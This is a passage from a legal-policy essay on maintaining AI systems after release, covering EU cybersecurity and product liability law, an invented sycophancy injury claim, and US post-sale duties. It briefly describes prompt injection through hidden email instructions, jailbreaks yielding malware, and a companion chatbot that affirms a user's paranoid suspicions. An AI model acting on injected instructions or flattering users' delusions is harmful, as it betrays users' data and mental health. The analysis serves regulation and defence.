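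Users have the least to do. Where automatic security updates are applicable, the Act requires manufacturers to switch them on by default and let users postpone them or easily opt out. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also ship security fixes separately from new features, so that users can get a fix without accepting other changes to the product. An AI developer can do this when the fix is a filter, but it is harder when the fix is retraining, because teaching a model to refuse one kind of request can change its answers to others.

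### How long the duty lasts

Under Article 13, the manufacturer sets the support period to reflect how long people will use the product, considering what users reasonably expect and what the product is for. The minimum is five years, or the expected period of use if that is shorter. At the time of purchase, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least 10 years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

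For example, a company might sell a smart speaker in January 2028 with five years of support. It could stop fixing newly found flaws in January 2033, but a fix released in December 2032 would have to stay available until December 2042. Someone who resets the speaker in 2037 could still install every old fix, although nobody would be repairing flaws found since 2033. The company could start removing the earliest fixes in 2038.

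The exception for short-lived products matters most for AI. DeepSeek changed the model behind one name ten times in nineteen months, and a developer could argue that nobody expects to use one version for more than a year. The Act limits this argument by letting the Commission set minimum periods for product categories where manufacturers offer too little support. Also, as Orrick explains, a later version of a software product counts as new only if the modification is substantial. Even then, the manufacturer must reassess the support period but need not restart or lengthen it. A chat app could therefore remain a single product, with a single support period, through several changes of model.

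Since April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations, makers of consumer connected devices in Britain have had to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, with an end date. They may extend the period but not shorten it. The law does not set how long this period must be, so a maker could lawfully promise only six months. Such a rule achieves little without enforcement, as shown by the Dutch shops that mostly failed to give complete update information. Still, a published date is useful even if few buyers read it, because a regulator or a court can hold the maker to it.

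Fixed maintenance periods suit devices, because owners keep them after the manufacturer has lost interest. They make less sense for a hosted model, because the developer can end the service whenever it likes. A simpler rule would make the duty to maintain it last as long as the model answers requests, including those from customers on pinned versions. A company may also close before a fixed period ends. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that is ceasing operations to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but it does not require anyone to take over the fixes.

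Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover older products too. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigating measure becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

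Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty to report continues after support ends. In 2034 the speaker's maker would have to report that criminals were exploiting a new flaw but would not have to repair it. This arrangement would be useful for old open-weight models, because their developers can still issue warnings long after they have stopped releasing fixes.

### Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

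The reporting duty applies only to certain security problems, which may not include an AI model's failures. The European Union defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the system owner's permission.

Prompt injection fits easily. Suppose a criminal hides instructions in an email, and an assistant app that reads the victim's mailbox forwards the victim's emails to the criminal. The criminal has exploited a weakness without the victim's permission. The same event might also count as a severe incident, since it compromises confidential data.

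The Act's requirements cover unauthorised access, confidentiality, integrity and the availability of functions, so inaccurate or sycophantic answers that no attacker caused fall under other laws. For example, if a homework helper recommends a dangerous dose of fever medicine to a parent, the product has a flaw, but nobody has exploited it.

A jailbreak is a borderline case under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act takes its definition of a cyber threat from a 2019 EU law, and that definition includes anything that could harm information systems, their users or other people. Read broadly, this covers a technique that makes a model write working malware, since the technique exploits a weakness and endangers others. NeuralTrust lists jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities that manufacturers must handle, though it sells AI security products and so gains from a wide definition. A draft European standard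 for high-risk AI, summarised in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, also treats inputs designed to make a model err as exploiting AI-specific vulnerabilities. But that standard supports the AI Act, so its wording does not settle what the Cyber Resilience Act means.

The narrower reading has better support in the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. Annex I requires products to protect commands, programs and data against manipulation that the user has not authorised, and in a jailbreak the user does the manipulating. If someone jailbreaks a model on their own laptop, the system's owner has given permission, so the flaw could hardly count as actively exploited. If the same prompt is used on the same model running on the developer's servers, the developer owns that system and has refused permission, so the case for reporting is stronger.

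A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates need not be reported, even if it counts as a vulnerability. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a new flaw does not by itself trigger the mandatory notice if there is no evidence of malicious exploitation. A developer may therefore know for months that its safeguard fails and not have to report it until someone abuses the flaw. From December 2027, though, developers would have a separate duty to fix without delay any jailbreak that counts as a vulnerability.

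The Act also excludes some AI systems because of how people reach them. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* reports that, under the Commission's guidance, remotely run software is not a covered product merely because users can access it. A chatbot that people use only through a web browser therefore falls outside the Act. If the developer also offers a phone app that cannot work without the chatbot, the app is a covered product. The model on the server is then covered too, because the developer's remote processing counts as part of the app if one of the app's functions needs it.

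When an independent company builds an app using a model it buys access to, the Act still covers the app. The model probably doesn't count as part of the app, because the Act excludes cloud services that others design and develop outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The app's maker must still secure the app against bad output from the model. Orrick notes that the Commission may issue further guidance on the overlap with the AI Act, which could resolve some of these cases.

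An AI rule can avoid both difficulties by covering any system that people in the jurisdiction can use, wherever it runs, and by defining flaws without reference to hacking. It might, for instance, define a safeguard failure as a repeatable way of making a system do something the regulator has listed as unacceptable. If the list came from the developer's own policy, the developer could reduce its duties by promising less.

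### Schedules, ordered fixes and performance duties

A rule can specify who must maintain a system and for how long, and the system can still be poorly maintained. Regulators have tried setting a timetable, ordering specific repairs and requiring a level of performance.

China sets a maintenance timetable for generative AI in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. Providers should keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated at least weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. An inspector can check this quickly by comparing dated copies of the files. But a provider can comply by adding a few useless keywords each week, and a longer list will not stop an attacker who avoids the listed words. The standard partly compensates by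 also setting pass rates. For example, a model should refuse no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer, which discourages providers from meeting safety targets by blocking everything.

The US Federal Aviation Administration issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive specifies the affected models, the required inspection or repair, and a deadline, which may be set in flights or flight hours. An operator breaks the law each time it flies an aircraft that does not comply. The manufacturer usually develops the repair, but the operator is responsible for complying because it has the aircraft and can ground it.

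For AI, a regulator could identify a defect in a model version and prohibit companies from running that version without the fix after a set date. Hosts could comply even if the original developer had closed. Such a directive would not cover defects the regulator does not know about, and the regulator can choose the wrong remedy. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but the order left the aircraft's software unchanged. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

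The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission leaves more of the method to the operator. Its Maintenance Rule, which took effect in 1996, requires a plant to monitor important equipment against goals that the plant sets according to how much the equipment matters for safety, unless it can show that preventive maintenance keeps the equipment working. If a backup pump fails too often, the plant can no longer show this, and it must set goals for the pump, monitor it and correct the problem. The plant must review the whole programme at least every 24 months. It must also weigh the failures that maintenance prevents against the time that maintenance takes equipment out of service.

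The corresponding rule for an AI filter would set a maximum rate of successful attacks and a maximum rate of false refusals, and leave the developer to choose how to meet them. The rule needs to allow for chance variation in test results. Suppose the limit on successful attacks is 2% and an outside tester makes 1,000 independent attempts each month. A filter that lets through exactly 2% will produce 20 successes on average, and will exceed 20 in more than four months out of ten. If the rule requires corrective action only above 30 successes, this filter will trigger it in a little over 1% of months, but a filter that has worsened to 3% will escape it in roughly half. The regulator can detect the worse filter more often without more false alarms by paying for more attempts.

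The comparison with pumps is imperfect because filters face attackers. Publishing a pump's weaknesses does not make it fail more often, but a filter's measured performance depends on which attacks the tester tries. If the tester repeats last year's attacks, the filter will appear to work well even if newer attacks can get past it. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this by requiring effective and regular tests throughout the support period. Under the Commission's guidance, according to Orrick, manufacturers may not mechanically repeat unchanged tests and should review whether new threats call for new ones.

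A performance duty is the best basis for AI maintenance rules, because it does not tie the law to today's techniques and is based on what users need. Refreshing the tests often would keep the results reliable. The regulator should also be able to order a specific repair when a serious defect affects many systems and the firms responsible are slow to act. Small deployers may prefer such an order, because they have no staff who could design a test programme.

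### Retirement instead of repair

A developer can also meet its duty by withdrawing the system. Maintaining old versions takes money and attention, and each version in service gives attackers another one to study. Under Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that knows its product does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. A developer can withdraw a hosted model immediately for all users, which a manufacturer of door locks cannot do with locks already installed.

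Retirement still harms people who depend on the old version. Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, so that they can test a replacement. The notice may not reach people who use the model through a deployer's product, and the model may not be retired everywhere at once, as the 143-day gap for Claude 3 Haiku showed. A retirement rule should therefore apply to hosts as well as developers and set the same end date for both, unless the host agrees to take over maintaining the model.

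Some users want a particular model rather than the service it provides. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Customers noticed at once when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which complicates the idea that developers neglect upkeep because customers don't notice. They protested and wanted the model back, even though OpenAI had urgently rolled back one version for sycophancy a few months earlier. OpenAI had not presented the replacement as a safety recall, so the episode does not show that users would resist one. But a developer that expects such protests may keep a model it would rather retire, and a legal end date would let it blame the law for the retirement.

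Developers could also avoid maintenance by retiring a model, and a support period would protect nobody if they could do this at any time. A fair rule could let developers retire a hosted model after reasonable notice if they offer a safer replacement at no extra cost. Someone who bought a device on a promise of support until 2033 should get either the promised fixes or compensation. If a model poses an urgent danger, the developer has to withdraw it first and give notice afterwards. Developers could store the withdrawn weights for researchers, since the danger to users comes from running the model.

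### Models that nobody can recall

If a developer removes an open-weight model from its website, the copies on other people's computers will continue to work. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and places lighter duties on organisations that provide sustained support for software intended for commercial use. Many open-weight models may not qualify as open-source under the Act, because their licences restrict use or their developers withhold the source code. Whether or not a model qualifies, a business that builds it into a product takes on the manufacturer's duties, including checking the model carefully before using it.

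Duties on hosts cover the copies that serve the most people. A company that sells access to an open-weight model can replace the version, add a filter and cut off an abusive customer, just as a developer can with its own model. Sites that distribute weights have less control, since they cannot change or delete a file after someone has downloaded it. They can still take down a dangerous version, attach a warning and, if they keep records, notify people who downloaded it earlier.

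Some checking of released models already takes place. CMS reports that security researchers found around 100 models on one large repository that run malicious code on the user's computer when loaded, and that the platform's scanning partner reported about 350,000 unsafe or suspicious findings. Attackers can evade the scanners simply by using an unusual compression format. Dangerous abilities in the model itself are harder to detect than malicious code, and no scan of the file will reveal them.

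Hosts' duties also don't cover people who run models privately, some of whom may be the most determined to misuse them. The last chance to reduce the risk from this group is before release. A developer that cannot withdraw its model should therefore test the version an attacker could have, with refusals removed by fine-tuning and useful tools attached. If that version would give serious help with, say, a biological weapon, refusal training does not justify publishing the weights. A hosted model with the same ability might be acceptable because the developer can monitor accounts and respond to new attacks.

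Stricter testing before release has drawbacks. Researchers and small firms gain a great deal from models they can inspect and adapt, and large developers can more easily afford the testing. The benefit of testing may also be temporary if another developer, perhaps in a country without the rule, publishes an equally capable model a few months later. These objections are weakest for the few abilities that could cause mass harm, because even a delay gives others time to prepare. They are much stronger for ordinary faults such as rude answers or mediocre medical advice, which businesses can fix in their own products.

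Regulators will therefore have to accept that some copies will never receive a fix. This is tolerable when a student uses a copy at home to draft essays. When a hospital or bank runs one, the law can require the organisation to replace it once the developer's support ends. Developers can help by publishing the date support will end alongside the weights, and by clearly warning users about any serious flaw found later. The Cyber Resilience Act permits manufacturers to keep public archives of old software if they clearly tell users about the risks of running unsupported versions. Developers of open-weight models could do the same, so that a researcher who needs the 2026 version can find it and a hospital choosing a model can see that this version is no longer supported.

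## Claiming for a missing update under European product liability

Regulators enforce maintenance duties such as those in the Cyber Resilience Act, but fines do not go to the people harmed by a neglected system. In the European Union, those people can seek compensation under product liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

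According to recital 51, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates". A developer that knows of a flaw can therefore repair the system, withdraw it, or leave it running and pay the people it injures. The last option is riskier than under ordinary negligence law. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that its engineers acted reasonably, that a hacker was also to blame, or that the user accepted a limit on damages in the terms of service. National law cannot cap the damages either.

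### An invented claim

Germany has already passed its law implementing the directive, so suppose the claim arises there. In February 2027 an American developer releases a hosted model. In June a company in Cologne launches a companion app built on it, and keeps using the February version because its tone suits the app. In September 2028 researchers publish conversations in which the model, after several hours, begins to agree with users' unfounded suspicions, and newspapers report the findings. The developer retrains its newest version within a month but leaves the February version unchanged.

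Lena has used the app since the summer and has come to believe that her colleagues are spying on her. The app agrees with her night after night. In January 2029 a hospital admits her, and a psychiatrist certifies a psychotic episode. She misses five months of work and pays for part of her therapy herself.

### Whether the chatbot counts as a product

Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 law. Article 4 of the new directive includes software, and recital 13 names AI systems, including those accessed through the cloud. But the same recital excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files, so the directive may not cover harm caused by what a chatbot says.

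Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, doubts that the directive covers harm caused by a chatbot's answer, such as medical advice given to a user with a fever. Traffic data in a navigation system helps determine whether another product works safely, but the chatbot's answer does not, and recital 13 excludes information from the directive. He also compares the situation to the *Krone* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column gave harmful advice.

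Lena can argue with good reason that a newspaper column is the same for every reader, while the app generated its answers for her, and that the flaw lies in how the program responds during a long conversation. Recital 32 keeps a manufacturer liable if it "designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" that causes harm. The directive also compensates psychological injury, which software causes mostly through what it shows or tells people. Still, no court has decided this point, and her claim is most likely to fail on it. If a homework helper told a parent the wrong dose of fever medicine, the parent would have a harder case, because a single wrong sentence is much more like a newspaper column.

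### Whom Lena can sue

The company in Cologne is a manufacturer because it developed the app and sells it under its own name. The model's developer is also liable if the model is a defective component that made the app defective. Lena can then recover the full sum from either company, and the two settle their shares between themselves. If neither had been based in the EU, she could have claimed against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative there.

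Article 12 lets a small firm that supplies a software component agree with the maker of the finished product that the maker will not recover damages from the supplier. This does not help a small deployer that builds on a large developer's model, because the deployer is the one that would need to recover damages. Unless it can negotiate a contract that makes the developer contribute, it has to rely on whatever right of recourse national law gives it.

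### The date on which the court judges the product

Under Article 7, if a manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, the court judges the product as of the moment it left that control. The two companies would like the court to judge the model as it stood in February 2027, before anyone had reported the flaw. But a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else. In January 2029 the developer could still have put a filter in front of the February 2027 version, and the Cologne company could have moved its app to the newer version. The court can therefore consider what the public could rightly expect after the newspaper reports. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) describes the result as a "de facto obligation" to keep up with current safety standards.

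This rule suits a product that someone eventually stops updating. But a hosted model may never leave the developer's control, and the article gives no date for that case. The day of the injury seems the only sensible date to use.

Lena must also show that the app was less safe than the public at large could expect, whatever she personally expected. The developer's repair of its newest version helps her, but she also needs other evidence, such as the researchers' tests of the February version, because Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists. Without that provision, every improvement would amount to an admission that the previous version was defective, which would discourage developers from making improvements. A line in the terms warning that the app can make mistakes would not protect the companies from liability, since under recital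 31 a warning does not cure an otherwise defective product. The maker should also have foreseen that lonely people would talk to a companion app for hours.

### Evidence and presumptions

Lena has her chat history and some newspaper articles, but the companies hold nearly all the other evidence. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. She could ask when the developer first learned of the flaw, how the February version performed in later tests, and who decided not to update it. She could also ask which version, system prompt and filters produced the answers she received. Abraham and Bucknall found that companies rarely publish enough to establish this. The disclosure duty also covers documents that a defendant would have to compile from its records.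 The court can protect trade secrets, and the companies can request evidence from Lena too, perhaps including medical records that show whether her illness began before she used the app.

German courts can also order disclosure by third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, which goes further than the directive requires (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). If Lena sued only the Cologne company, the court could still order the developer to produce its test results. But a third party may refuse to reveal its business secrets, and the court will not presume from its refusal that the product is defective. The court does presume this if a defendant ignores a disclosure order, so Lena is better off suing both companies.

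The directive contains other presumptions, which companies can rebut. A court presumes a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes, and a chatbot agreeing too readily is a much less obvious malfunction. The court also presumes a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

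For AI, that second presumption depends on which legal duties count as requirements for the product. Freshfields thinks the AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity do, but doubts that its rules on risk management and post-market monitoring do, because they govern the provider's procedures. Yet the firm also gives failing to maintain a risk management system as an example of a breach that can trigger the presumption, so the question is unsettled. If the monitoring rules do not count, a developer could stop monitoring its released systems, in breach of the Act, without making it easier for an injured person to prove a defect. Lawmakers can avoid this doubt by writing the duty as a requirement on the system itself, for example that its filter must block a set share of current attacks.

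Proving causation may be harder for Lena than proving the defect, since psychotic episodes can have many causes. If the app is defective and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. But judges decide what is typical mainly from similar cases, so this presumption will give little help to the first victims of a new kind of failure. Article 10(4) may help her more. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. She does not have to explain how the model works or why that makes proof difficult.

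National courts may apply this last presumption differently. According to the law firm Jones Day, Sweden's draft law requires the claimant to seek disclosure before relying on excessive difficulty. Finland's draft does not, although requesting disclosure may strengthen the claim. Sweden also regards the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, which the EU legislature expressly sought to avoid in recital 48.

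### The rule on missing updates

Under one defence in Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. This is reasonable for a ladder that rusted in a damp garage. But Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, including the software itself, a substantial modification, or a lack of software updates "necessary to maintain safety".

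Lena may not need this rule. The February model has not changed, so its tendency to agree with suspicious users was present at release, although nobody had reported it. The rule matters more when a product's surroundings change after sale. For example, a filter might stop every known attack when an assistant goes on sale, but two years later an attacker might use a new method to take over the assistant and delete a family's photographs. Under Article 11(2), the maker cannot defend itself by showing that the assistant was safe when sold if it could still have supplied an update that would have kept it safe.

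The better reading of Article 11(2) is that it covers failures that involve no attacker, including sycophancy, dangerous medical answers and other failures that the Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves to other laws, provided that the chatbot's words are not excluded as information. A defendant could argue that only security fixes count, because recital 51 refers to updates that "address cybersecurity vulnerabilities and maintain the safety of the product". However, the article has no such limit. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but does not let them override an article's wording. Article 11(2) also separately covers defects caused by software within the manufacturer's control, whether or not an update is missing.

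How Lena describes the defect could still affect whether she wins. Suppose the developer's tests show that the February version confirms a false suspicion in 10 of every 1,000 long conversations, and the repaired version in 2. If her conversations were like those in the tests, the repair would have had about an 80% chance of preventing what happened to her. If the repaired version failed in 6 of every 1,000, the chance would be 40%, and the companies could argue that the missing update probably made no difference. She should therefore claim mainly that the February version was itself defective, and use the missing update to answer the defence that the defect came later.

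### Defects that nobody could have found

A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, so a developer cannot rely on this defence just because it did not look for failures. The defence fails in Lena's case because the researchers had published their findings four months before she went to hospital.

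If she had fallen ill in August 2028, a month before publication, the companies would have had a stronger defence, but it would probably still have failed. OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, so developers knew to test for sycophancy. The defence is more likely to succeed when the harm comes from a wholly new kind of attack.

The defence in Article 11 refers to knowledge at release "or" during the period of control, so a developer might claim that ignorance at release is enough. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which fits better with the rest of the directive. On that reading, the defence weakens as soon as someone publishes the flaw. The directive sets no grace period for preparing a fix, although a court could consider how much time had passed in deciding what the public could expect.

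Member states may keep or introduce stricter rules on this defence, within limits. Jones Day reports that Finland's draft omits it, as Finnish law has long done, while the Swedish and German drafts keep it. Lena might therefore win a case in Helsinki that she would lose in Cologne.

### When the user refuses an update

Recital 51 protects manufacturers when the supply or installation of an update is outside their control, for example because the owner does not install it. Article 13 also lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was at fault, and recital 55 gives negligently failing to install an update as an example. The fault of a third party does not reduce the injured person's claim.

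The developer will argue that it supplied the update by repairing a newer version, and that the Cologne company declined it by staying on the February version. But Lena herself refused nothing, the company is a third party in relation to her, and the developer still controlled the February version. A developer that lets customers keep a pinned version therefore also bears the risk that they delay updating, and it needs a contract that allows it to end the pinning when safety requires.

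A person who runs the app on a phone and postpones updates is in a weaker position. Whether they were negligent will depend partly on the wording of the update notice. Someone who ignores "bug fixes and improvements" for a month is easier to excuse than someone who dismisses a warning that the current version has encouraged users to stop taking their medicine. Developers therefore have a financial reason to describe safety updates plainly.

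### Time limits

Lena has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. Her illness may have kept her from learning about the flaw, and she may need longer to find out whose model was inside the app. The companies would cite the newspaper reports to argue that the three years began earlier, so she would be wise to sue before January 2032.

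Her right also expires ten years after the product was first available on the market, which means early 2037 for the model and mid-2037 for the app. If an injury is slow to appear, the limit is 25 years. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but smaller updates do not. Izquierdo Grau considers the fixed limit a poor fit for products that keep changing, although he accepts that most will be obsolete within ten years. If a chat app changes a little every week but never substantially, someone who joins in its eleventh year might have no claim. The directive does not specify whether a hosted service is placed on the market once or separately for each new user.

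### What the law does not compensate

The table applies the directive's limits to Lena and to people with other losses.

| Loss | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Lena's therapy bills and lost wages | Covered, because they result from a medically recognised injury |
| Her pain and suffering | Covered where national law allows it, as German law does |
| Savings that a healthy user loses by following the app's investment tips | Not covered, because the loss is purely economic |
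| Family photographs that an assistant deletes | Covered, unless the owner can restore them free of charge |
| Client files that an assistant deletes from a freelancer's laptop | Not covered, because the freelancer uses the data for work |
| The laptop itself, which the freelancer also uses at home | Covered, if the assistant damages it |
| Private messages that leak | Not covered, though data protection law may help |
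| A job applicant's rejection by a biased ranking tool | Not covered, because discrimination alone does not count |
| A shop's lost sales during a breakdown | Not covered, because only natural persons can claim |

Distress short of a medically certified condition is not enough either, so users who grieved over the removal of GPT-4o would have had no claim. Someone defrauded with the help of a jailbroken model would also have no claim if they lost only money. The law therefore does not cover many of the harms people expect from badly maintained AI, including most of those the job-applicant assistant could cause.

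The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped some people whose losses fall outside the product liability rules. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove in national courts through disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption that the fault had led to the AI system's output. It was not limited to injury, property damage and data loss, so a rejected job applicant could have used it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claimants now depend on each country's existing rules on fault, contract, discrimination and privacy.

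### Why a developer might leave an old model alone

A substantially modified product counts as a new product. Under recital 40, if the modification is a software update, the new product dates from the day of the update. This creates a problem for models that reached the market before the directive applied. For example, a developer may still be serving a model in 2028 that it released in June 2026. If the developer leaves the model alone, injured users must rely on the 1985 rules, under which the developer can dispute that software is a product and argue that the defect arose later. If it substantially modifies the model, the new law applies and a new ten-year liability period begins. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about a decade.

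The developer could conclude that it is safer not to touch the old model. Jones Day warns that any substantial modification "or update" after the date may bring a product under the new law. The directive is narrower. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, Article 4 treats a modification as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or raises the risk. A filter that only blocks harmful requests usually won't count as a substantial modification, so the model stays under the old rules. A filter that also blocks a health assistant's answers to emergencies could count as one, since it creates a new hazard.

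The position is less certain for high-risk systems, because the AI Act's broader definition sets the threshold for them. An update that combines a safety fix with new tools carries the most legal risk, so developers have a reason to release the fix separately. Exempting tested safety fixes from the AI Act's definition would also help. Even without that exemption, leaving a published flaw in an old model could still leave the developer liable, because injured people can sue for negligence under national law, and a withheld fix is strong evidence of carelessness.

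The emphasis on control may distort decisions for longer, because it will remain after old products disappear. A court will judge an open-weight model by its safety when the developer published it, because the developer's control of the copies ended then. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the Cologne company had built its app on such a model, Lena could have sued only that company. A device maker could also try to avoid liability for missing updates by selling a product that cannot receive them, though a court might well find that the public expects a connected device to be repairable.

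### National laws and the United Kingdom

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. By June, Jones Day counted only Hungary as having adopted its law, and ten other states as having published drafts. Germany published its Act in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. That month, Legal 500 described Spain as still at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had published no draft, although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

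Delay matters to claimants because courts generally cannot apply a directive directly against a private company. In a country that is late, someone in Lena's position would have to rely on the old national law, interpreted as favourably as its wording allows, or seek compensation from the state for its delay. States may make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it gives them a choice, but their wording can still differ. Lithuania's draft, for example, omits the requirement that psychological harm be medically recognised.

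Northern Ireland must implement the directive too, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), but the rest of the United Kingdom need not. Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. The provisional proposals on its *Product liability* page would treat software and AI systems as products however people receive them, allow compensation for psychiatric harm and lost data, and restart the ten-year limit after a substantial modification. The list does not mention missing updates, though the Law Commission wants to adapt the existing defences to digital products. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government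 would then decide whether to legislate.

Its most distinctive idea is a rule on evidence for cases of exceptional difficulty. According to Mondaq, the defendant would either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to rebut a presumption that the defect exists. If Lena lived in Leeds and her losses came to £60,000, the companies could accept the defect, with damages starting at £30,000, or contest it and risk paying the full sum. A quick partial payment might suit someone who cannot afford a long dispute about a model's inner workings. It might also suit a developer that would rather pay half than disclose its test results, but other users would then lack evidence of the flaw.

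The consultation also asks whether AI models should count as products alongside AI systems (Marks & Clerk, *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law*, 2026). If they did, Lena's claim against the developer would not depend on whether a court regarded the bare model as software or as part of the app. The consultation also asks whether to set a minimum level of harm for personal injury claims (Lewis Silkin, *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law*, 2026). Lena would easily meet any such minimum, but the developer might then owe nothing for a flaw that gave thousands of people a few bad nights.

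## Claiming for a missing update in American courts

In the United States, Lena's chances would depend partly on where she lived, because product liability is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case. Many courts consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1998. It has no binding force until a court adopts it. Under the Restatement, a seller that learns of a danger after the sale must often warn people about it but seldom has to repair the product. European law is stricter, because a manufacturer that could have supplied a safety update cannot defend itself by showing that the defect arose after release.

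### When a seller must warn

Section 10 makes a seller liable for harm that results from its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. That depends on four conditions:

1. The seller is aware of a serious danger to people or property from the product, or would be if it took reasonable care.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
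3. A warning can effectively reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

A judge must find enough evidence for all four before a jury may consider the claim. *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), decided by a federal court in New Hampshire, shows what that evidence can look like. In 2006 Roderick Jenks fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack and was seriously injured. The manufacturer, Textron, had put a warning against riding there on the dashboard, where a person on the back would not see it. In 2003 a lawyer for the family of someone who died in a similar fall had written to Textron, asking for a warning on the back. A company lawyer asked for more details but apparently did not pass the letter on. Textron also knew which dealer owned the car, because the dealer used to ask it for replacements for worn stickers. The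 judge predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would adopt section 10 and let the claim proceed.

States differ, though. New Jersey has a statute on dangers that a manufacturer discovers after sale, as Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains. Bexis (2024), on a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, cites rulings under Illinois, Mississippi and Oklahoma law that reject even a duty to warn.

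The developer of a hosted model could usually meet the conditions on knowledge and contact, since it can study conversations and show users a notice on screen. It is less certain that users can act on the notice. A clerk who learns that an assistant makes up refund rules can check the rules, but someone already convinced that her colleagues are spying on her may not trust a notice saying that the app encourages false suspicions. Like a label, a warning also does not protect victims who never used the product.

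### Why a seller rarely has to repair

Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall or the seller has voluntarily begun one. The claimant must also show that the seller did not act reasonably in carrying it out. Courts usually treat a duty to retrofit (to repair or improve units already sold) the same way.

The Restatement's commentary, which Bexis quotes, gives two reasons against a duty to recall products. Manufacturers would face "incalculable costs" if every safety improvement created a duty to recall older products, and government agencies are better able to gather the data needed to decide on a recall. New York's highest court refused to create such a duty in a case about a lift truck, because the claimant's reasons for wanting a recall were the same as his reasons for thinking the truck should never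 have been sold. An Illinois appeals court feared that manufacturers would have to guarantee that their products always met current safety standards. A Georgia court added that buyers would probably pay for recalls through higher prices.

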